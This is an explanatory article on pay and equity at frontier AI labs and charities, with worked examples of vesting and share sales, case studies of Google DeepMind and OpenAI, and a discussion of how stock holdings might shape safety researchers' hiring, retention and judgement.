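# Pay, Equity and Who Works on AI Safety

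## How AI researchers are paid, and how pay could affect safety work

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it). Some of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Charities, universities and government institutes do the rest.

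These employers compete for many of the same people but pay them differently. All of them offer a salary, but the labs also offer equity, meaning ownership in the company or a claim on its value, which can be worth far more than the salary. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). Charities can't offer equity because they have no owners.

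Equity might change who takes a safety job, who stays in it, and what they are willing to say or decide about the company. How strongly it could do so depends above all on when the employee comes to own the shares and when they can sell them.

### Salary, bonuses and shares

A salary is paid in cash, and both sides know the amount in advance. A bonus is an extra payment, yearly or one-off, that an employer may give to reward good work or persuade someone to stay. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to some of its top researchers and engineers, and that some of them received millions of dollars.

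Equity usually comes as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day it grants the option. *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, a guide from the US National Center for Employee Ownership, uses the example of an employee with options on 1,000 shares at $10 each. If the shares reach $25, the employee can still buy them at $10 and gains $15 on each, or $15,000 in all. If the shares fall below $10, the employee has no reason to use the options, and they may expire worthless.

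A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met set conditions, most often a period of service. Computershare's *A guide to stock plan fundamentals* points out that RSUs carry less risk than options, because the employee pays nothing for the share and the RSU therefore keeps some value as long as the share does.

Both kinds of grant vest, meaning that they become the employee's own in stages, and an employee who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. Grants commonly vest over four years. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) explains that under a one-year cliff, the first 25% of the grant vests only at the end of the year. An employee who resigns or is dismissed in the eleventh month gets no shares.

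Competition for staff has led some AI companies to shorten or drop the vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before receiving any shares. The industry standard is twelve months, but OpenAI halved its cliff in April 2025 and told employees that December that it would drop it altogether, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). xAI had made a similar change over the summer. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares arrived. The change also means that a new safety researcher who comes to distrust the company after a few months can object or leave without losing all their equity, though most of the grant vests in later years and is still at stake.

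### Turning shares into money

Employees of an unlisted company mostly cannot sell vested shares to the public, as employees of a listed company can, so their wealth may exist only on paper for years. They may still owe tax on it. In the United States, someone who exercises an ordinary ("nonqualified") option owes income tax on the gain even if they sell no shares, according to NCEO.

Unlisted companies deal with this by arranging tender offers, in which staff may sell some of their stock. OpenAI held one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. It completed a third in August 2026, worth about $7 billion, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI bought these shares itself, from current and former employees, whereas outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had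 bought the shares in earlier sales. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, before the August sale.

In Anthropic's staff share sale earlier in 2026, employees sold less than the $5–6 billion of stock that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that some employees expected a better price after the company listed. Employees who hold their shares for this reason are choosing to keep their wealth tied to the company.

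A stock market listing doesn't let everyone sell their shares right away either. Insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement to sell little or none of their stock for a set time, because a rush of sales could push the price down. Almost all lock-ups used to last 180 days, but in recent years companies have varied the terms, partly to let employees sell earlier, the law firm Cooley (2025) reports. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, for example, its staff, former staff, consultants, officers and non-founder directors could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches of locked-up stock, from all holders, are released on four dates between December 15 and February 2. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares is released after the company's annual results, and the rest in steps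 over the next year.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher joins a lab and receives 100,000 RSUs when the share price is $10, so the grant is worth $1 million before tax. The RSUs vest evenly over four years. Soon after the grant, the share price rises to $50 and stays there, making the grant worth $5 million before tax.

After two years, half of the shares have vested. If the researcher leaves then, they keep 50,000 shares worth $2.5 million and forfeit the same number.

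If, for illustration only, a charity would pay this researcher $150,000 a year and the lab pays the same in cash, the stock is the whole difference in pay. Over the first two years, the charity would have paid $300,000, while the lab has paid $300,000 plus $2.5 million in stock. The difference is the same over the next two years, so moving to the charity at the halfway point would cost the researcher $1.25 million a year, more than eight times the charity's salary. If the share price had never moved, the cost would have been $250,000 a year, which is still a lot of money, but a person with savings and strong convictions might accept it.

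The table shows the position of someone who leaves after two years. Its last column replaces the RSUs with options on the same 100,000 shares, at an exercise price of $10.

| Share price after the grant | RSUs kept | RSUs forfeited | Gain on vested options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $50 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Stays at $10 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Falls to $5 | $250,000 | $250,000 | nothing |

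When the share price halves, the cost of leaving drops to $125,000 a year, and someone holding options would lose nothing by leaving unless the price recovered. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell by about a fifth soon after listing, from $111.50 at the open on their first day to $88.30 at the close two days later, though that was still above the $83 at which the company had sold them.

Two people on the same team can lose very different amounts by leaving. A colleague who joins after the rise, also with a $1 million grant, receives only 20,000 units, because each is now worth $50. If the price then holds steady, leaving after two years costs that colleague $500,000 and the earlier recruit $2.5 million. How strongly equity encourages someone to stay therefore depends a good deal on when they joined, and any study that averages over a whole company will obscure this difference.

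How much unvested equity discourages a person from leaving also depends on where they want to go. When Meta recruited from its rivals in 2025, with packages of up to $300 million over four years, its offers included payment for the equity that recruits would forfeit, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. A rich competitor can buy out unvested shares, but a charity or a government institute almost never can, so the same grant may discourage moves out of the labs much more than moves between them.

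### Why a few researchers earn so much

Pay at the top of the field has climbed quickly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top pay at up to $500,000 in 2017 and at more than $700,000 for the most senior engineers around 2023. *The economics of superstar AI researchers*, from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, estimates that a postdoc, a junior academic on a temporary contract, earns roughly $50,000 a year, an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab roughly $1 million, and a star roughly $30 million or more. The lab figure comes from pay data for two grades of OpenAI researcher. The figure for stars is the least certain because it comes from news reports.

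A star who earns 30 times as much as an ordinary lab researcher is not necessarily 30 times better. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can turn into enormous differences in income. Economists now call this the superstar effect, and it requires two conditions.

One condition is that a single person's work must be able to serve a very large market. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives the example of Enrico Caruso. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people could hear was a local one, but afterwards people around the world could hear Caruso. The other condition is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality. In Rosen's words, "a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to a single outstanding performance."

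Both conditions have to hold. With reach alone, an employer could get the same result by hiring several cheaper people. Where quality matters but reach is small, as with a plumber who can mend one sink at a time, a slightly better worker would earn only slightly more. Official US wage data fit this pattern. Epoch AI found that actors at the 90th percentile of earnings make 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

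The essay argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, all served by the same few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach everyone at once. If a lab's favourite candidate would make its product worth ten cents a year more to each of a billion users than the runner-up would, the difference is $100 million a year, and the lab could rationally pay a large part of that to hire the favourite.

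Several very good researchers may not be able to substitute for one star, because labs have limited computing power and can run only so many large experiments. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten, where a star draws insights from three and a very good researcher from two. Additional very good researchers would likely find the same two insights. Racing between labs makes a star more valuable still, because even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a great deal if the prize is vast.

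The essay acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. Top researchers know trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Either could raise their pay without any superstar effect. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality. Existing tests, such as RE-Bench from the evaluation organisation METR, use small, isolated tasks that are very different from working on millions of lines of code with many colleagues. Labs may also be misjudging how much quality matters.

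According to the essay's notes, if good research takes many separate skills whose effects multiply, a few people will earn far more than the rest for that reason alone. This could strengthen the case for large pay gaps, as Epoch AI suggests, but it also means that no one can tell from the pattern of pay which explanation is right.

Rosen's theory implies that charities will struggle to match labs' pay for safety researchers, even if the work is just as valuable. A safety technique can spread as widely as any other advance, since every lab can use a published method. But a charity that publishes one earns nothing from its use, so it gains no money to bid for the researcher who found it. Rosen's argument also offers charities some comfort, because a pay gap of 30 to one may reflect a much smaller gap in ability. Few safety researchers will ever receive a star's offer, and the pay gap that matters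 to most of them is probably the one between a charity or university salary and the ordinary lab researcher's $1 million.

### Sorting, retention and judgement

Pay can affect safety work in at least three ways, and arguments about it often run them together.

The sorting effect is the effect of pay on who takes which job. For example, a new graduate who wants to study how AI systems deceive people might be offered $150,000 a year by a charity and $1 million a year by a lab for similar work. The graduate has student debt and chooses the lab. This could be bad for independent research but still good for safety overall, if the lab uses the work or if high pay attracts able people who would otherwise have gone into finance.

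The retention effect is the effect of pay, especially unvested or unsold equity, on who stays. The researcher in the worked example decides after two years that a government institute would be a better place to work, but puts off the move because $2.5 million of their equity has yet to vest.

The judgement effect is the way holding equity changes what a person concludes, says or decides about the company. For example, a lab employee with $2.5 million in shares might have to report on whether a new model is safe to release. If a warning would delay the launch and cut the share price by 10%, giving it would cost the employee $250,000. Plenty of people would give the warning anyway, but the claim is that such stakes shift reports on average, perhaps without the person noticing.

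Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, used data from three sources to test whether the size and pattern of option grants to middle managers fitted a wish to make people work harder, to attract certain people, or to keep them. They rejected the first explanation for plans that cover all staff and found the other two consistent with the data. Attracting and retaining people are therefore plausible reasons for paying in equity. The study is weaker evidence about safety researchers, because it examined why firms make such grants, long before the AI boom, and did not test whether employees who hold shares judge their employer more kindly.

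Each effect needs its own evidence. Records of which offers people accepted and which they turned down would help show sorting. Retention effects should appear in the timing of departures, such as a cluster of resignations after a large vesting date or the end of a lock-up. The effect on judgement is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing people who have the same information and role but different amounts at stake. Without that comparison, sorting can be mistaken for an effect on judgement. People who already think well of a lab are more likely to join it, so if they later defend it while holding its shares, the shares may not have influenced their view.

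A single change in pay terms can also have opposing effects. Removing the vesting cliff makes a job more attractive to take and easier to leave in the first year. The effect of tender offers is even less clear. The prospect of one may keep a researcher at a lab, but a researcher who has sold $2.5 million of stock can afford to spend the next decade at a charity on $150,000 a year.

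## Google DeepMind: a safety team paid in the stock of a large listed company

Google DeepMind pays its safety researchers partly in publicly traded shares. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, and they took an interest in its dangers from the start. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, responded to sceptics, who sometimes suggest that AI companies fund safety work for show. He wrote that in 2010 essentially two organisations worked on AGI safety, and that a visible link to the subject hurt anyone's prospects. Rohin Shah has an interest in this argument, because he helps lead DeepMind's safety team and was recruiting for it, but the dates support him.

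Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Neither side confirmed the price, which press reports put at between $400 million and $650 million, according to Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that Facebook had also bid. Hassabis later told Business Insider that he had insisted on keeping the research team in London. Google's money let DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research with less worry about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

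### What DeepMind spent on staff

A widely repeated figure for DeepMind's pay is $345,000 per employee. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* credits it to a New York Times estimate and mentions it alongside Google's 2014 purchase of the company, but it fits DeepMind's UK accounts for 2016. DeepMind spent £104.7 million ($137 million) that year on "staff costs and other related costs", according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017). That works out to $345,000 each for about 400 people.

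DeepMind did not publish its headcount, so 400 may be wrong. *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017), a press report, put the number at 500 to 600, which would lower the cost to between $228,000 and $274,000 per person. But Hassabis said in late 2017 that staff had doubled to 700 in a year, which implies about 350 people at the end of 2016 and a cost of $391,000 each. All these per-person figures overstate pay, because the line in the accounts also covers travel, office hardware and software.

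eFinancialCareers (2019) found that DeepMind's staff costs roughly doubled in 2017 and again in 2018. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives the 2019 total.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Approximate headcount | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £44.2 million | unknown | unknown |
| 2016 | £104.7 million | 350 to 600 | £175,000 to £299,000 |
| 2017 | £200 million | 700 | £286,000 |
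| 2018 | £398 million | 838 | £475,000 |
| 2019 | £468 million | 1,000 | £468,000 |

The headcounts for 2018 and 2019 date from after the end of each financial year. DeepMind was still growing, so the true cost per head in those years was probably somewhat higher. At first, its own income fell far short of these costs. In 2016 its revenue was £40.2 million, all from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An independent lab with the same income could not have paid these wages without outside investors.

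The accounts have since become much less useful for this purpose, because other Alphabet companies now employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. For 2024, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* gives administration expenses of £1,114 million, down from £1,391 million the year before. The fall came from lower charges within the group, and nobody can work out average pay from the total.

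OpenAI's British subsidiary, which still employs its own staff, spent £258 million on an average of 110 people in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Share awards made up £168 million of the total, or about £1.5 million each. The cost per person is roughly five times DeepMind's in 2019, though some of the difference comes from six years of rising pay. OpenAI's 110 people also include sales staff as well as researchers.

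### Alphabet stock and stock in an unlisted lab

Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advert posted in August for jobs in the United States, offers a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, a target bonus of 15%, and equity. At the top of the range, salary and target bonus come to about $291,000 before any stock. Google's July advert for the same job in London gives no pay range, and neither advert gives the size of the stock grant. Alphabet makes the grant at its own discretion and does not guarantee one.

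These grants are restricted stock units in a company whose shares trade every day. Once they vest, employees can normally sell the shares at a known price and spend, invest or donate the money. Staff at an unlisted lab usually have to wait for a tender offer or a listing, and either can be delayed. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, Ingham reports, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public that year, citing concerns about AI safety.

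Alphabet's size also makes it unlikely to fail, but makes a tenfold rise in its share price unlikely too. Whether a researcher should prefer Alphabet shares to equity in an unlisted lab depends on the lab's odds of success and on how much money the researcher already has.

Suppose someone can choose between $1 million of Alphabet stock units and $1 million of stock in an unlisted lab. Suppose also that Alphabet's price stays flat, while the lab's stock either rises tenfold or becomes worthless. The lab's stock is worth more on average if its chance of success is above 10%. Most people would want better odds than that, because the first million dollars matters more to them than the tenth.

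Economists often model this by assuming that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. A researcher with $500,000 in savings who takes the Alphabet units ends up with $1.5 million (three times their savings). If they take the lab's stock, they end up with either $10.5 million (21 times their savings) or their original $500,000. The two choices are equally good when the chance of success, *p*, satisfies *p* × log 21 = log 3, which gives *p* = 36%.

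The table repeats the calculation for a richer researcher, and for a more mature lab whose stock will either double or halve.

| Outcome for the lab's stock | Chance needed to match Alphabet on average | Chance needed with $500,000 saved | Chance needed with $5 million saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold or becomes worthless | 10% | 36% | 17% |
| Doubles or halves | 33% | 44% | 36% |

A new graduate with little saved should therefore lean towards Alphabet unless they are very confident in the lab, while someone who has already made several million can afford the risk. Unlisted stock will also tend to attract people who expect the lab to grow quickly. The case for taking that risk weakens as a lab matures. At the $852 billion valuation of its August share sale, OpenAI would have to be worth about $8.5 trillion for a new recruit to make a tenfold gain.

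Alphabet stock probably has a weaker effect on judgement too. In the earlier example, a safety warning cut a lab's share price by 10% and cost an employee with $2.5 million in stock $250,000. Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing, so a delay to one of its Gemini models should move the share price much less. If the price fell by 1%, the same holding would lose $25,000, and an employee who sold each batch as it vested would have less at stake. But the company still decides who gets promotions and discretionary grants, and selling shares doesn't remove that pressure.

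### Notice periods and non-competes

Besides granting stock, DeepMind has used non-compete clauses in Britain, which bar a former employee from joining a competitor for a set period. Former staff said that six-month clauses were common, including for people who had worked on Gemini, and that senior researchers had received one-year terms, according to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google called the terms standard market practice. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes the year as "garden leave", in which the person draws a salary but does not work.

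Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, made the issue public in March 2025 when he wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He urged people not to sign such contracts. Microsoft was competing for the same researchers, so he had an interest in the matter, but the former employees' account of the terms agrees with his.

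Non-competes may deter moves between labs more than equity does, because a rival can pay a researcher for lost stock but cannot make up for a year away from a field that changes every few months. Their effect on moves to charities and government institutes is less clear. The reports concern people who wanted to join competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and a safety charity that sells nothing may not count as a competitor. In that case, non-competes would make independent organisations relatively more attractive to someone leaving DeepMind, whereas unvested stock makes them less attractive.

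Some British contracts also include a lifelong ban on criticising the company. After researchers protested in November 2026, Google said it would drop such restrictions for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

Much less is public about special stock grants, the other obvious way to keep people. One very large sum spent on one researcher and his team became known because it was part of a deal between companies. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay the chatbot start-up Character.AI $2.7 billion in a deal that gave Google non-exclusive rights to the start-up's technology and brought one of its founders, Noam Shazeer, back to Google.

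### The departures of 2026

Shazeer left again less than two years later. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had become one of the leaders of Gemini. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and called the decision difficult (Quartz, 2026). Within days John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind.

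Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list, so their stock could offer more upside than that of companies already on the market. It also listed other things top researchers consider, including computing power, a lab's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* took the two exits as a sign that neither money nor prestige could hold such people. That goes too far in Shazeer's case. If he had already received his share of the Character.AI money, it gave him no further reason to stay, and we can learn little from the deal about whether a large unvested grant would have kept him.

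In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), three current and two former employees attributed departures from DeepMind to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and found themselves building products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish some kinds of research.

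Nolan's article draws on data from Zeki, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

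Of those who left, 39% went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then expected to list. Stock ahead of a listing cannot explain the moves to Meta, which has been a public company for years. It also doesn't fully explain the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI, because both were expanding much faster than DeepMind and would have hired many of its people anyway. Some of the best-known leavers got unlisted equity by founding companies, and Google cannot match a founder's stake in a new company. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, now valued at $5.1 billion.

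Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should help distinguish between these explanations. New recruits there now receive shares with a public price, as they would at Google. If the prospect of a listing was the main attraction, fewer people should move from DeepMind to Anthropic, at least compared with the number who move to OpenAI.

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper works on safety. Their moves show that Google can lose people it badly wants to keep, even after spending heavily, but both men could choose almost any employer and negotiate their own terms. An engineer on the safety team's advertised salary has less to gain from switching and may care more about how each company handles risk. Even a safety researcher's move to Anthropic would be hard to interpret, because until November it brought both unlisted stock and a job at a company founded over safety concerns.

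### The safety team

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. Today's AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of two earlier groups and works on severe risks from advanced AI, while other teams handle the everyday safety of Google's products. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post from August 2024, reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. In a comment on the post, a team member estimated its size at between 30 and 50, depending on who is counted. Combined, the two rates mean growth of about 90%, so a team of 40 in August 2024 would have had about 21 members at the start of 2023.

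The team nearly doubled while Anthropic and OpenAI could offer stock with far more room to rise, so Alphabet's stock units were evidently good enough to recruit with. But Shah thought in early 2025 that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, even though Google is a much bigger company.

Pay may not have been what held the team back. Shah described people as its biggest bottleneck by far, and guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same increase in computing power. But he warned that growing by more than about 25% in a short time could make each extra person a net loss. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the team looks for people who already believe that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's survival, and very few applicants reach the final interviews. Higher pay would attract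 more applicants, but not necessarily more of the people the team wants.

The post's case for joining cites the importance of the work, access to frontier models, the influence of Google's decisions on policy, and good colleagues, but doesn't mention pay. This omission is weak evidence that candidates don't care about pay, since a team that screens for commitment has good reason not to advertise it.

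In his 2025 post, Shah was also unsure whether Open Philanthropy, then one of the main charitable funders of AI safety, had spent more in total on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team. He left out some of the funder's largest AI grants because he considered the work outside technical safety, and he counted the team's computing costs as well as its wages. Even so, a lab team of a few dozen people may have cost about as much as a major funder's whole programme of technical safety grants.

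The team has published less about its size and turnover since then. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe risk assessment work that the team once did largely by itself and that now involves many groups across Google, so a headcount for the team alone would miss much of it. They also mention that many of the team's "alumni" now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They say this in a passage about mentoring outside researchers, and some of these alumni work at DeepMind, so "alumni" probably refers mainly to people the team has mentored. The passage does not show how many of the team's own members have given up unvested Alphabet stock to work for a government institute or a charity.

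## OpenAI: from charity salaries to equity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015 because they wanted to develop AI without having to earn a profit. The charity competed with Google and DeepMind for researchers but had no shares to offer them. OpenAI now gives its staff some of the largest stock grants in the industry. Its history therefore allows a rough comparison of one employer before and after it offered equity, although much else about OpenAI changed over those years.

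### What the charity paid in 2016

US charities must file a yearly tax return that names their best-paid staff. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, including $7.1 million (63%) on pay and benefits, according to a copy of its return on the data site Siviq. It reported 52 employees. DeepMind's staff and related costs that year were about 19 times OpenAI's spending on pay and benefits.

*AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) made the return widely known in April 2018. Sutskever, the research director, received more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher, received more than $800,000 for only part of a year. OpenAI had hired both men from Google.

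| Employee | Salary | Bonus | Total with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, research director | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,912,282 |
| Ian Goodfellow, research scientist | $208,243 | $600,000 | $819,862 |
| Pieter Abbeel, technical staff | $175,000 | $250,000 | $429,360 |
| Vicki Cheung, research engineer | $297,917 | none | $303,768 |
| John Schulman, senior researcher | $275,000 | none | $280,596 |
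| Greg Brockman, chief technology officer | $175,000 | none | $180,801 |

A charity could therefore pay a few people very well. OpenAI reported no equity-based pay. The three bonuses made up about a quarter of all its spending on staff and partly served the same purpose as stock grants at a company. But donors had to supply all the money, and a bonus, unlike stock, can't grow in value once paid.

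Relying on donors also made the payroll fragile. Nearly all of OpenAI's $13.8 million income in 2016 came from gifts. About $3.8 million of it matches a $3.75 million loan from Altman plus interest, so he apparently turned the loan into a donation large enough to cover more than half the payroll.

Brockman, a co-founder, earned less than a tenth of what Sutskever did. Some people were evidently willing to join for an ordinary engineer's salary, while the charity had to bid for others. The return lists building a safety team among the year's achievements but does not separate safety researchers' pay from everyone else's, so we can't tell which group they belonged to.

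### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff into it. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. It said the new structure would let it raise capital and "attract employees with startup-like equity." Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* cites a Wired report that the change was an effort to compete with corporate research groups such as DeepMind.

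Recruitment was one of the stated reasons, but computing was probably the larger one. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees. Paying each of them what Sutskever earned in 2016 would have cost roughly $190 million a year, so salaries alone would have taken years to use up billions.

The original charity's board controlled the company, while investors and employees became limited partners, with a financial stake but no role in running the partnership. OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each partner in advance, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

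OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps on their profits. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits", according to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The post also cites reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

The founders recognised that financial stakes could affect judgement, at least for directors. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without them could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Staff faced no comparable rule. They signed paperwork that opened with a large purple box warning that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The warning didn't reduce what they stood to gain from commercial success.

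### Profit participation units and what replaced them

OpenAI gave employees their stakes as profit participation units (PPUs) instead of RSUs or stock options, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity*. A PPU was a claim on future profits, but Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, reported that OpenAI was still not making a profit in October 2025. Staff made money from PPUs by selling them to investors in tender offers that OpenAI arranged.

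PPUs also had a cap. According to a talk transcribed in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), the cap was higher for people who joined earlier. Once OpenAI had paid everything it owed to investors and staff, it would become a nonprofit again. For later recruits, the cap was reportedly ten times the value of the original grant, and they could not sell any PPUs in their first two years.

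Suppose a researcher received $2 million of PPUs with a tenfold cap in early 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. Ignoring dilution from new units, the grant would have reached its $20 million cap when the company was worth $290 billion. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, a $2 million grant of ordinary shares from early 2023 would have been worth about $34 million, but the PPUs would still have been capped at $20 million.

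A cap of this kind changes an employee's incentives. Employees below the cap gain from growth much as shareholders do, but those who reach it gain nothing from further growth and still lose money if the company's value falls. They might then favour caution, or they might sell as soon as they can and lose interest in the long term. Little is public about how strictly OpenAI applied the caps to its staff, so it is hard to tell how often either happened. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* describes this part of the system as unclear.

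The caps ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Nolan (2025) reported that the new corporation could issue traditional equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share in any rise in its value in proportion to their holdings. After the change, current and former staff and outside investors together held 47% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

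The change was good for anyone who expected OpenAI to become enormously valuable, since profits above the old caps would have gone to the charity. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the loss to the charity at hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate depends on OpenAI growing far beyond its current size, as did the value of the old promise to the charity. Employees' incentives also became simpler, because a dollar of growth is now worth the same to a stockholder however large the company gets.

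### The crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. The board reinstated Altman after five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

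The staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a tender offer, and investors had begun to pull out and to consider valuing the equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and in February 2024 Thrive Capital bought employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%. Units worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about $2.8 million in the sale, and might have been worth nothing if it had fallen through.

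So it is easy to believe that employees revolted to protect their equity. Several other explanations fit the same events:

- They trusted Altman more than a board most of them rarely dealt with, and the board had given them only a vague reason for the firing. The letter itself accused the directors of undermining both the mission and the company.
- They wanted to keep working together on the same research, and the company seemed to be falling apart.
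- Signing was cheap. Microsoft's offer meant that nobody who signed would be out of work, and as the list of names grew it became awkward to be missing from it.

Several hundred of the employees who signed must have been ineligible to sell units in the pending tender offer, which counts against the idea that the sale drove the revolt. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, new employees had to wait two years before selling, and more than 90% of staff signed. The ineligible employees still owned units that might be worth a great deal later, so this is weaker evidence against the influence of equity in general.

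Sutskever's conduct is also hard to explain by money alone. He was one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, and a few days later he signed the letter demanding that the board resign. As an early employee, he presumably held a large stake both times. But by the time he signed, the company was at risk of collapse, which threatened his life's work as well as his wealth.

Carrying out the threat would not have protected anyone's equity either. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, their OpenAI units would have lost most of their value, and the promise of a job did not guarantee that the units would be replaced. The letter makes financial sense only as a bluff, or if signatories believed the units were already close to worthless.

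Comparing employees with large and small holdings would usually help separate these explanations, but it doesn't work well here because almost everyone signed. If employees with a few months' service signed about as often as those with millions of dollars in vested units, the size of a holding cannot explain much about who signed. Owning equity might still explain why the revolt was nearly unanimous, since even new recruits had something to lose, but testing that would require a similar crisis at a lab that pays only salaries.

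Equity gave nearly every employee a financial reason to want Altman back, in addition to loyalty, job security and the wish to keep the team together. Nobody has shown that the staff would have behaved differently without the equity. The Harvard chapter favours the financial explanation but says it "can only speculate" about what happened.

### Does equity cause "amoral drift"?

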